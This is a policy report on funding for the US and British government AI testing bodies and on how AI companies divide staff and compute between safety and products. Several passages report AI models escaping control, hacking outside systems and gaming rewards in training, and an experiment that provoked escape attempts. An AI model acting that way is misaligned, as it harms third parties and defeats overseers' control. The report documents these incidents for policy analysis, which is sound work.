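With the space shuttle, the White House budget office held a technical agency to less money than it wanted. By contrast, two presidents from different parties have asked Congress for more AI testing money, but Congress has so far given CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, about $10 million a year.

| Fiscal year | White House request | Authorisation | Sum provided |
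|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None, because the centre did not yet exist | None enacted | $10m |
| 2025 | $47.7m more for NIST's AI work, including the centre | None enacted | $10m |
| 2026 | $325m less for NIST as a whole | None enacted | Up to $10m, plus about $5m from a loan |
| 2027 | $28m by NIST's count, $27m by a House committee's | Proposed: $20m a year (H.R. 9363) or $100m (draft Great American AI Act) | The 2026 rate until 11 December 2026 |

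### Ten million dollars a year

Congress first funded the centre, known at the time as the AI Safety Institute, in fiscal 2024, the same year it cut NIST's budget by more than 10 per cent. *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, blamed the cut for serious problems in NIST's AI work and a growing backlog of building repairs. It warned that NIST might have to choose between its research and the safety of its employees. The group was arguing for a bigger budget, so it had reason to put this strongly. Still, a new centre inside a shrinking agency probably gets less help from the rest of the agency than the centre's own budget line would suggest.

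In his last budget, sent to Congress in March 2024, President Biden asked for much more. According to Akin's *President Biden Unveils Key AI Priorities in FY 2025 Budget Request*, the budget included $65 million for AI at the Department of Commerce. Of this, $47.7 million was an increase for NIST's work under Biden's executive order on AI, including the institute. The Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024) described the increase as $50 million for the institute alone. Public Knowledge (2025) described the $47.7 million as money for AI research, standards and testing. This is closer to Akin's account, so the institute would probably have received only part of the increase.

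Congress then funded fiscal 2025 with a full-year continuing resolution, which kept NIST's reduced budget and the institute's $10 million. The increase failed because Congress did not pass the ordinary spending bill that could have contained it, so no member had to decide that the institute's work was worth less than Biden thought. Public Knowledge and its allies were still asking the House for the $47.7 million when Congress turned to the 2026 budget.

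By then President Trump was in office, and his first budget request asked for $325 million less for NIST than it had received in 2025. MeriTalk quotes the White House complaining that NIST had paid for "curricula that advance a radical climate agenda". Congress refused the cut. In January 2026, the House and Senate agreed on spending bills that mostly ignored the cuts he wanted at science agencies, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*.

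NIST's total rose from $1,157.0 million to $1,847.1 million, but Gates and Szakal show that $663.2 million of the new total was for outside projects chosen by members of Congress. Funding for NIST's own laboratories fell slightly, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million. CAISI could again have up to $10 million, which at 3 per cent inflation was worth $9.4 million in 2024 prices.

Sources give different figures for the centre's 2026 budget. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gives it as $10 million, while NIST's budget office uses $11.0 million as its starting point for 2027. Transformer's figure is about $15 million because it includes part of a $10 million loan to CAISI, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. The loan helps explain why Transformer puts the funding of Britain's AISI at almost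 six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times. If CAISI's appropriation were frozen, its funding would fall to a third less than Transformer's 2026 total once the loan ran out.

### The request for 2027

In April 2026 the White House asked Congress to fund a much larger CAISI. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing, the request would raise AI spending in NIST's programme for emerging technologies from $56.0 million to $73.0 million. Of the $17.0 million increase, $16.053 million would expand CAISI and $0.947 million would cover adjustments to the previous year's base.

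Those two amounts probably explain why official papers give different figures for the request. Adding only the expansion to CAISI's $11.0 million gives about $27 million, the committee's figure. Adding the adjustments as well gives exactly $28.0 million, NIST's figure.

About $11 million of the expansion would pay for evaluating American and foreign AI systems, including their weaknesses and any threat they pose to national security. Another $5 million would pay for "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models" (the most advanced models) and for promoting AI that protects free speech and American values. The paper lists 34 new posts. The expansion comes to about $472,000 a year per post, so it presumably covers computing and other costs as well as salaries.

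This breakdown shows Congress what CAISI would do with another $16 million. It does not list the tests the centre considers necessary or their costs, so a member of Congress could not use it to work out whether $28 million was enough.

### The cut around the increase

In the same budget, the White House asked Congress to cut NIST as a whole by more than half, giving much the same reason as the year before. It complained of "wasteful spending" on climate curricula (Government Executive, 2026), which have no obvious connection with AI testing or most of NIST's other laboratory work.

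A cut of that size sounds like an attempt to dismantle the agency. NIST's own figures divide it as follows:

| What would shrink | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Outside projects chosen by members of Congress | $663.2m |
| Support programme for small manufacturers | $175.0m |
| NIST's own laboratories | $114.7m |
| Maintenance and renovation of NIST's buildings | $40.2m |
| Total | $993.1m |

Two-thirds of the reduction came from outside projects that Congress had funded for one year only, so leaving them out of the next request was hardly a judgement on NIST. The laboratories would have lost 13.6 per cent of their budget in a single year. That cut is smaller, but it matters more to CAISI, which works alongside them.

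CAISI's increase would therefore have come while most other laboratory programmes were losing money. Quantum research would have lost $28.0 million and biotechnology research $19.0 million. If CAISI had received its $28 million, the rest of the laboratory budget would have fallen by about 16 per cent, from $832.9 million to $701.2 million. Some of these cuts could also weaken CAISI. It tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, and it may need advice from the biologists whose budget the White House wanted to cut by a third.

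In explaining the cut, the White House objected to climate curricula. An economist might defend the request as moving money from less useful work to more useful work, but the White House's explanation did not include a comparison of that kind.

### What Congress did with it

The House committee's bill would give NIST's laboratories slightly less than the White House wanted, and NIST's breakdown of the bill has no separate line for CAISI. If NIST gave CAISI its full increase under this bill, it would have to cut other laboratory work slightly more than the White House proposed.

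The Senate bill would give NIST $1.1 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, mentions artificial intelligence among the fields the money should support but gives no figure for CAISI.

CAISI is running on a continuing resolution that ends on 11 December. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate committee, expects another resolution to last until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). If Congress passes nothing, agencies will lose their funding for the third time in 2026.

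The White House wants the next resolution to run until 31 March and has sent Congress a list of programmes that it thinks cannot wait that long for more money. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) picks out $2 billion for NASA's Moon programme, $5 billion for a missile defence system and more than $20 billion for submarines. CAISI is not among Akin's examples, but it may still be on the list, since a summary could easily leave out a $17 million increase.

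If CAISI gets no exception, it would receive about $5.0 million from 1 October to 31 March, at the rate of $10 million a year, compared with about $14.0 million under the budget the White House asked for. If Congress then granted the full $28 million in April, CAISI would have about $23 million to spend in the remaining six months, but could only then start filling most of its 34 new posts. It might well have money left over in September, and a budget official could take this as a sign that it had asked for too much.

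### Twenty million or a hundred million

Other members of Congress have tried to write CAISI into law. No statute defines the centre's duties, so an administration can change or abolish them fairly easily. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, sponsored H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would define those duties and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The authorisation is $8 million a year less than the White House had requested two months earlier.

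The bill's $20 million is the most it could provide under a House procedural rule, which Transformer explains prevents bills from giving agencies more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The figure was not based on a calculation of what AI testing costs. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that the money would let CAISI do roughly what it does now, but "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

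The $100 million figure comes from the draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte wrote with Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. Under that draft, CAISI would both test models and oversee auditors, and would need more staff, so the $20 million and $100 million figures cover different work.

At the June meeting, Obernolte nevertheless called $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities and offered an amendment to H.R. 9363 to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment, saying that "it is not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required", but hoped to have a better idea before the full House considered the bill.

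The procedural rule may also have been a reason. Sources told Transformer that it had stopped attempts to add more money, so the amendment might have failed even if Obernolte had brought a detailed estimate. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher figure but did not want to authorise CAISI in a way that would hold up the bill. The senior Democrat on the committee, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the $100 million.

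He had not changed his mind about the amount. In July he told a hearing that CAISI would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He pointed to that week's disclosure that an OpenAI model had escaped its developers' control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack is a good reason to want better testing, but it is little help in deciding whether the testing should cost $28 million or $100 million.

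A legislator proposed more than three times what the agency had requested, whereas Niskanen expected agencies, not legislators, to push for too much money. CAISI's managers may have wanted more themselves and lost the argument at NIST, the Department of Commerce or OMB, but OMB's secrecy rule would keep that hidden. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations urged the House to increase NIST's and CAISI's funding, but their letter did not say how much they should get.

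H.R. 9363 would require a study of whether CAISI should have more money and powers, and whether it should leave NIST. If the study estimates the cost of the work properly, Congress will have a better basis for setting CAISI's budget, although by then it may already have authorised $20 million a year for six years.

### Finding people to do the testing

Officials who want a larger CAISI usually talk about staff before computers. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the July hearing that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said experts in testing AI models could easily earn more at private companies, and he wanted them to join the government for temporary "tours of duty".

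Kratsios did not give a figure, but his description suggests that the number of posts is only part of the problem. A budget for 34 more people does not help much if the people CAISI wants turn down the salaries it can offer. CAISI would also have to replace its staff more often than an agency where people stay for a whole career, and every new tester needs time to learn the work.

Obernolte's bill would limit how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He offered an amendment to remove the limit, then withdrew that too because no one yet knew the right number. If the limit stayed and proved too low, the centre could have money for experts the law barred it from hiring.

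### Directors, reports and the White House

CAISI has also had trouble keeping directors. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head alongside his main job, and in November CAISI still had no permanent leader. This turnover may have discouraged researchers from leaving well-paid jobs to join the centre.

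The government also made less of the centre's work public. In May the Department of Commerce removed a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason. In June the administration halted CAISI's published assessments, two months after the White House had asked Congress for $5 million partly to pay for such publications. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and by then OpenAI was asking the government to give the centre more money and support.

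More money would not necessarily have made the administration listen to CAISI. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's technology only days before the government imposed export controls on the company's Mythos and Fable models. According to Transformer, these tests had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's close advisers.

The administration has since renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and brought it closer to those advisers. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by the news website The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Department of Commerce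 for the move. By November the arrangement was apparently still informal, and the Associated Press had learned of it only from two former officials who spoke anonymously.

The move could help CAISI if Kratsios, who has publicly supported more resources for it, persuades the White House to push for them. But if the three officials spend their time advising the White House while CAISI still pays them, its $10 million will buy less testing, even without a budget cut.

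### Who cut what

The White House asked for increases in CAISI's budget for 2025 and 2027. Congress let the first increase lapse in a continuing resolution, and another continuing resolution is now delaying the second. Appropriators mostly repeated the previous year's number, and nothing in this history suggests that they examined the centre's tests and decided that some were unnecessary.

The White House treated the rest of NIST differently, trying to cut its laboratories two years running. Congress largely resisted the first time, but the House bill for 2027 accepts the proposed laboratory cut almost to the dollar. The White House therefore looks more generous than Congress on CAISI's budget but less generous on NIST's total.

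It is harder to say whether $10 million is less than CAISI needs. The centre got that amount for 2026 and the White House wants $28 million for 2027, but the gap between two budgets doesn't measure what the centre needs. Obernolte's admission suggests that his committee had no engineers' estimate to compare with either figure. NIST may have prepared one, and it may have been higher or lower than $28 million.

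The record somewhat supports the view that control of a safety body matters more than its budget. In 2026, CAISI lost two directors and stopped publishing its reports, even though it had at least as much money, counting the loan, as in any earlier year.

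## Britain's AI Security Institute: a flat settlement, then an increase

Britain's AISI does much the same work as CAISI with far more money. In October 2025, the British government planned to reduce AISI's budget. A year later, before the next Spending Review, it announced an increase equal to half of AISI's four-year budget.

In 2023 the government announced £100 million for the taskforce that AISI grew out of. This was a single sum, so it does not show how much the taskforce could spend in any one year. The 2026 increase does not show annual spending either.

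### Less money to do the same work

The Spending Review of June 2025 gave AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, out of £2 billion for the government's plan to develop and use AI. That £2 billion also included up to £500 million for a new Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. Nobody could tell from these totals whether AISI's budget was going up or down, though its share looked generous.

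Four months later, DSIT published the yearly figures. AISI had £66 million in 2025/26 and would have £60 million in each of the next four years, an immediate cash cut of 9 per cent. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, the final year's £60 million will be worth £55.4 million in 2025/26 prices, a real-terms cut of 16 per cent.

Most of the department's other research lines were growing:

| | 2025/26 | 2029/30 | Change in cash | Change after 2% inflation |
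|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66m | £60m | −9% | −16% |
| UK Space Agency | £668m | £720m | +8% | about 0% |
| National Measurement System | £130m | £145m | +12% | +3% |
| UK Research and Innovation, the main research funder | £8,811m | £9,986m | +13% | +5% |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency | £184m | £400m | +117% | +101% |
| All published lines except EU programmes | £10,515m | £12,039m | +14% | +6% |

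AISI was the only one of the eight British bodies and programmes listed by DSIT that was due to have less cash in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. Raising its budget in line with inflation would have cost about £37.5 million more over the four years, less than a thousandth of the department's £58.5 billion for research. The department could have found that sum, so someone either preferred to spend it on other research or thought AISI could manage without it.

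DSIT's only explanation was a footnote describing the funding as enough "to maintain current operations". This is hard to reconcile with a cut unless the £66 million included one-off costs, such as equipment, or AISI could do the same work more cheaply, and DSIT did not say whether either was true.

The footnote also measured AISI's needs by what it was already doing in 2025. But AISI has to keep up with new models, so it could fully maintain its operations and still check a smaller share of what the models can do each year. The same measure might be reasonable for a body that inspects bridges, since bridges change little from year to year.

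### The Budget of October 2026

The four-year plan took effect in April 2026 and lasted less than seven months. On 24 October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI "an additional £120 million". The Chancellor, John Healey, included it in his first Budget four days later, along with several other security measures:

| Measure | Sum |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including a £100m laboratory | £165m |
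| AISI | £120m |
| Centre to find weaknesses in important computer systems | £70m |
| National Cyber Shield, which will use AI to defend against hackers | £60m |
| National Agentic Security Unit, to respond to AI systems that escape control | £40m |
| Cyber security for hospitals, schools and other public services | £24m |
| Total | £479m |

The last two sums come from Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026). Without them, the total is £415 million, the same as the AI security figure in *Budget Bytes* (2026) by techUK, a trade association for technology companies.

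AISI and the National Agentic Security Unit together get £160 million, a third of the total. They are the only recipients that deal mainly with the behaviour of AI systems, so most of the money is not for AI safety. The biosecurity laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats, and the Cyber Shield will use it against hackers.

The biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, twice what the government is paying for the laboratory. The credits do not fund AISI, so neither company can cut the institute's budget over a test it dislikes. But relying on these gifts gives the government a little more to lose in a dispute with the companies.

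### How many years, and whose money

HM Treasury did not say how many years AISI's £120 million was meant to last. In the same announcement, it said that £23 million for a new AI Economics Institute would cover the next three years. The period makes a large difference to what AISI can do:

| If the £120m covers | AISI's budget each year | Real change from 2025/26, by the last of those years |
|---|---|---|
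| 2027/28 and 2028/29 | £120m | +71% |
| 2027/28 to 2029/30 | £100m | +40% |
| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £90m | +26% |

These figures add the new money evenly to the planned £60 million and assume 2 per cent inflation. The second row seems the most likely, because the new money would last until the end of the existing settlement. In the first, AISI would get the most money at once, but its budget would return to £60 million in 2029/30 and it would have to dismiss many of the people it had just hired. The next Spending Review may change the later years. In all three cases, AISI gets much more over the four years than if its budget had only kept up with inflation.

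The increase is new money for AISI, but it may not be new money for research. techUK, which had asked the government to give AISI more, calls the AI security funding "new money". It had reason to welcome the increase, but its judgement is a little more credible because it complained in the same article that the Budget had repackaged existing money for quantum technology.

Still, the government could have taken the £120 million from other science. DSIT's 2025 plan left £3.1 billion of its research settlement out of the published table, and DSIT had reserved the right to move money between programmes. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) says that all the Budget's policies are "fully funded", but that would be true whether the money came from taxes or from other research.

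### What happened before the increase

Several AI incidents that year had given ministers reasons to act. In July an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, a news agency report in The Straits Times, also mentioned security incidents during Anthropic's testing. It emerged in September that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics.

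Then, on 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites because of critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. The agency reported that AI models had found the flaws. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a ‘world first’* described a single flaw and credited its discovery to a researcher, Ryan Austin, so the AI may have been helping him.

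The Treasury did not mention any of these incidents when it explained AISI's funding. It said it wanted Britain to stay "at the forefront of understanding AI capabilities and risks", and argued that the country would get the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure and businesses could withstand attacks. According to Koopman, Healey argued in the Commons that AI showed the need for the state more clearly than anything else. The Budget document, quoted in Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), gave a more general reason: "The risks increase as AI becomes more capable and widely deployed."

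These are reasons to spend more on AI testing, but they do not explain why the sum should be £120 million. The announcement did not list the tests AISI would add or their costs. As with the proposals for CAISI, an outsider cannot tell whether anyone worked out how much was needed before choosing the sum.

Other parts of the government responded more directly to the incidents. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on how to respond to serious incidents caused by AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision. The government would also look at how to identify and report near misses, and at the risk of AI systems evading human oversight. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks.

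### Did the incidents produce the money?

Political scientists call an event that suddenly draws attention to a problem a *focusing event*. John Kingdon made the idea well known in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He argued that governments tend to act when they recognise a problem, someone already has a workable proposal, and the politics are favourable, a moment he called a policy window. A disaster can help open one, but Kingdon thought it was seldom enough by itself.

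Thomas Birkland defined the term "focusing event" more strictly in *After Disaster* (1997), as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm. The harm falls mainly on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland compared American politics after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes led to more policy discussion than hurricanes did, partly because an organised community of scientists and engineers was ready to use them to argue for better precautions.

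Much of the British sequence fits. AISI's planned budget did not change between October 2025 and the summer's incidents, and it rose soon after them. A proposal was also ready, since techUK had asked for more AISI funding in its September submission to the Treasury. It was easy to adopt because AISI already existed and the government could give it more money without a new law. Britain also had a new Chancellor, who had not made the earlier plan and could change it without admitting a mistake.

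The contents of the package fit the publicised incidents less well. Those incidents all concerned computer security, but the largest sum went to protection against biological threats. The National Cyber Shield was not a response to the summer's incidents, because the government's cyber security centre had first announced it in May, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). This is consistent with Kingdon's account, in which people keep proposals ready and wait for a chance to get them funded. The incidents may therefore have affected when the government paid for the Shield more than whether it wanted one.

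The PHP flaws come close to Birkland's definition because officials and the public learned of them together, though the harm was spread across much of the world. But they came two days before the Treasury's announcement, when officials had almost certainly already settled the £120 million. The earlier incidents left more time for a response, but the companies whose models caused them probably knew before the public did, and few people outside the industry suffered obvious harm.

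The companies involved were American, but by November the US Congress had still not approved an increase for CAISI. The White House had requested one in April, before the attack on Hugging Face, and a member of Congress later used the attack to argue for a larger CAISI. So an increase can be proposed without one of these incidents, and the incidents do not guarantee that it will be approved.

Kingdon's theory can also explain the American case, since Congress was struggling to pass any spending bills. Like Rasmussen's model, the theory can therefore fit either outcome. Birkland's approach is easier to test because he looked at political attention separately from its results. A researcher could count how often MPs asked about AISI before and after July 2026 and see whether the questions came before the Treasury changed its mind.

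The £40 million National Agentic Security Unit is the clearest evidence that a focusing event affected funding, because the unit's job is to investigate and respond to incidents like the summer's. Those incidents probably made AISI's £120 million easier to justify too, but a new Chancellor worried about more capable models might have approved the increase without them.

### AISI and CAISI compared

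CAISI's loan only partly explains why Transformer's ratio of AISI's funding to CAISI's is almost six and the Associated Press's is about eight. The answer also depends on which year of AISI's budget one uses. At an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound, the possible ratios are:

| AISI's budget | CAISI at $10m, without the loan | CAISI at $15m, with the loan |
|---|---|---|
| £60m, the plan for 2026/27 | 8.0 | 5.3 |
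| £66m, in 2025/26 | 8.8 | 5.9 |

Transformer's figure matches the larger British budget divided by the larger American one, and the Associated Press's matches the smaller British budget divided by the smaller American one. Neither figure need be a mistake, though the two outlets may have used slightly different exchange rates or made other adjustments.

The ratio could soon change a lot. If AISI's new money covers three years, its annual budget will be £100 million, or about $133 million. That would be more than 13 times CAISI's budget if Congress keeps the centre at $10 million, but less than five times if it grants the $28 million the White House wants.

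The difference in staff is smaller than the difference in funding. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many people as CAISI, so on its figures AISI has up to twice as much money per employee. Some of this money presumably pays for computing and outside research. It may also help AISI offer better salaries, but British and American pay differ too much for the ratio to show this.

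AISI's larger budget does not give it a right to access the models it wants to test, most of which belong to American companies. In October, the Cabinet Office announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models and said this followed work with the leading developers and the US government. AISI may therefore depend on the US government for some of its access.

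## How AI companies divide staff and computing power between safety and products

Government testers such as AISI and CAISI see a model only after a company has built it. Earlier safety work depends on the company's own staff, who share a budget with the people building and selling its products. No legislature debates that budget, and companies publish little about it.

The scarcest resource in the budget is usually computing power, or *compute*, meaning time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. A chip running a safety experiment can't be used to serve paying customers or train the next model. A company can't quickly buy more chips, since its rivals want the same ones and a data centre takes years to plan and build. In Big Technology's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman names a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems as the company's top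 two product priorities, and says OpenAI will not have enough compute even for those.

Safety researchers need chips because they often have to train a model to answer a research question. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that tested whether flawed training environments, the artificial settings in which AI models practise tasks, cause dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 environments in which it could score well by cheating. In simulated tests, the model then tried to break out of its confinement and attack other computer systems. It had not behaved nearly as badly before this training.

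OpenAI allotted each team's compute from a budget it reassessed every quarter, according to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budget meetings. A team could count on its share for only about three months, whereas a British agency knows its planned funding for several years.

### The promise of July 2023

OpenAI once promised to protect safety research from this competition. In July 2023, its *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist, would lead it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend). The team gave itself four years and planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use "vast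 amounts of compute" to run it on a large scale.

OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligent AI. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported that Leike called this "not a small amount" on Twitter.

How much computing power OpenAI promised depends on the wording. The words "to date" limited the promise to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so later purchases would not count. This limit was easy to miss, and the South China Morning Post left those words out, writing of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". The timing was also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether to expect 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent every year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the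 total in the fourth.

These readings differ greatly for a fast-growing company. The table shows a hypothetical company that has 100,000 chips in the first year and doubles its stock every year.

| Chips for alignment | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all the chips the company has | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 |
| 20% of the original chips every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
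| 5% of the original chips every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1% of the original chips for three years, then 17% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 17,000 |
| Company's total chips | 100,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 |

Over four years, alignment would get 15 times as much compute under the most generous reading as under either of the last two. Under the 5 per cent reading, it would have about 0.6 per cent of the company's chips by the fourth year.

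### Refused requests and resignations

The team lasted less than a year. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They also said the company's leaders routinely refused its requests for flex compute. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. Others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

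Most of the sources thought the team's compute shortages got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever then stopped working with the team, which left it with no member who had enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. Another source said the shortages had begun well before November.

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", according to CNN (2024). He also accused OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other parts of the company.

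Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Leike's statement makes their account considerably more credible because he put his name to it. But nobody has published how many chips the team asked for or received. It would also help to know how often OpenAI refused other teams. If even its leading products lack enough chips, some refusals are to be expected and need not mean that the company cared less about safety. However, OpenAI had promised this work a fixed amount of computing power, and had made no such public promise to most other teams.

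### What OpenAI said in reply

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike publicly and wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe.

Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company also argued it was better to put the researchers inside its main research arm than to keep them apart. This argument has some merit, because researchers who work alongside the people training a model can influence it earlier. But it is harder to see how much safety research receives once it has no budget of its own, just as a NIST testing programme is easier to cut when it has no separate budget line.

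In July 2024 five senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its promise of computing power for safety research. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024), asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company would uphold its promise to allocate 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety-related research over several years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024), so OpenAI did not have to give the actual percentage.

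Altman posted the next day that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company", according to the text NDTV reproduced. He was partly right, because OpenAI had not promised all the compute to one team. In its 2023 announcement, it called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. However, it promised the compute for one problem, the control of superintelligent AI, and described the new team's work as an addition to existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If that existing work counts towards the 20 per cent, OpenAI could keep the promise without adding anything.

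OpenAI's promise to give safety work a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023 runs for four years, until July 2027. If the promise lets OpenAI leave most of that computing power until the end, the company has not yet broken it. The promised amount is probably a much smaller share of the computing power OpenAI has now, and the company does not seem to have published how much of it has gone to safety so far. The only widely reported figure for staff comes from a former researcher, who said in August 2024 that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of highly capable AI had left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). This is one person's count, and it does not show how many replacements OpenAI hired.

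### Engineers and chips moved in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have since described moving far more resources than the Superalignment team had. All of these figures come from the companies themselves.

Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. The effort began in early April, before Anthropic discovered incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. The company had concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, partly because its new Mythos model was a tempting target for thieves. It also moved some researchers from training models to safeguards and security, and stopped work on most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before going back to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

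Anthropic also had a problem that hiring more engineers might not have solved quickly enough. By spring it was producing training environments faster than it could check them for flaws, so it froze changes to them for about a month. If developers make 80 environments a week and reviewers can check 50, the backlog grows by 30 a week. A four-week freeze lets the same reviewers check 200, enough to clear almost seven weeks of backlog. During the actual freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using. Slowing product work served the same purpose as a larger safety budget, but it would not appear in a count of safety staff.

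OpenAI made its changes after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out plans to secure its research systems, expand its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and do more alignment research. The company paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. By November it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, such as those for running code. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must now pass a safety review before moving to the next stage of development, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions. OpenAI has also let in outside evaluators as part of its commitments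 under September's White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, however, thezvi argues that they have less access than Altman had pledged.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to compute costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This figure is unrelated to the 20 per cent of 2023. The cost is added to that of other work, so monitoring's share of OpenAI's total computing depends on how much of that work the company monitors. If a job that needed 100 chips now needs 120, monitoring takes a sixth of the job's total. If a company monitors only half of its work, monitoring takes one-eleventh of the company's total.

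### Why the shares are hard to compare

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to publish the share of its staff or compute that goes to safety. Even if both did, the figures might not cover the same work. Anthropic divides its public safety goals into security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. OpenAI's 2023 announcement also mentioned work on bias, disinformation and people's overreliance on AI.

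A company with 2,000 employees might have 60 people working on alignment, 90 on safeguards, 150 on security and 50 on policy. It could truthfully say that 3 per cent of its staff work on safety if it counts only alignment, or 17.5 per cent if it counts all four groups. Most of the security staff would belong in a safety budget, but many of the policy staff would not. Anthropic's 150 engineers are harder to classify, because reliability work can mean keeping a paid service running.

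Compute is also hard to classify. In February 2026 Anthropic threw away three days of training on a version of Mythos because the model had started gaming its rewards. The company did this to make the model safer, but an accountant would probably record the lost compute as a cost of training Mythos. Some alignment work also makes a product more useful, so one company could count it as safety work and another as product work.

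### Do the people who decide understand the work?

At OpenAI, technical leaders rather than finance officials turned down the Superalignment team's requests. McGrew ran research and Murati was the chief technology officer, so they could follow a technical argument far better than an OMB examiner could, and they had the power to act on it. Leike probably knew more than either of them about what alignment research needed, but he could only ask them for it.

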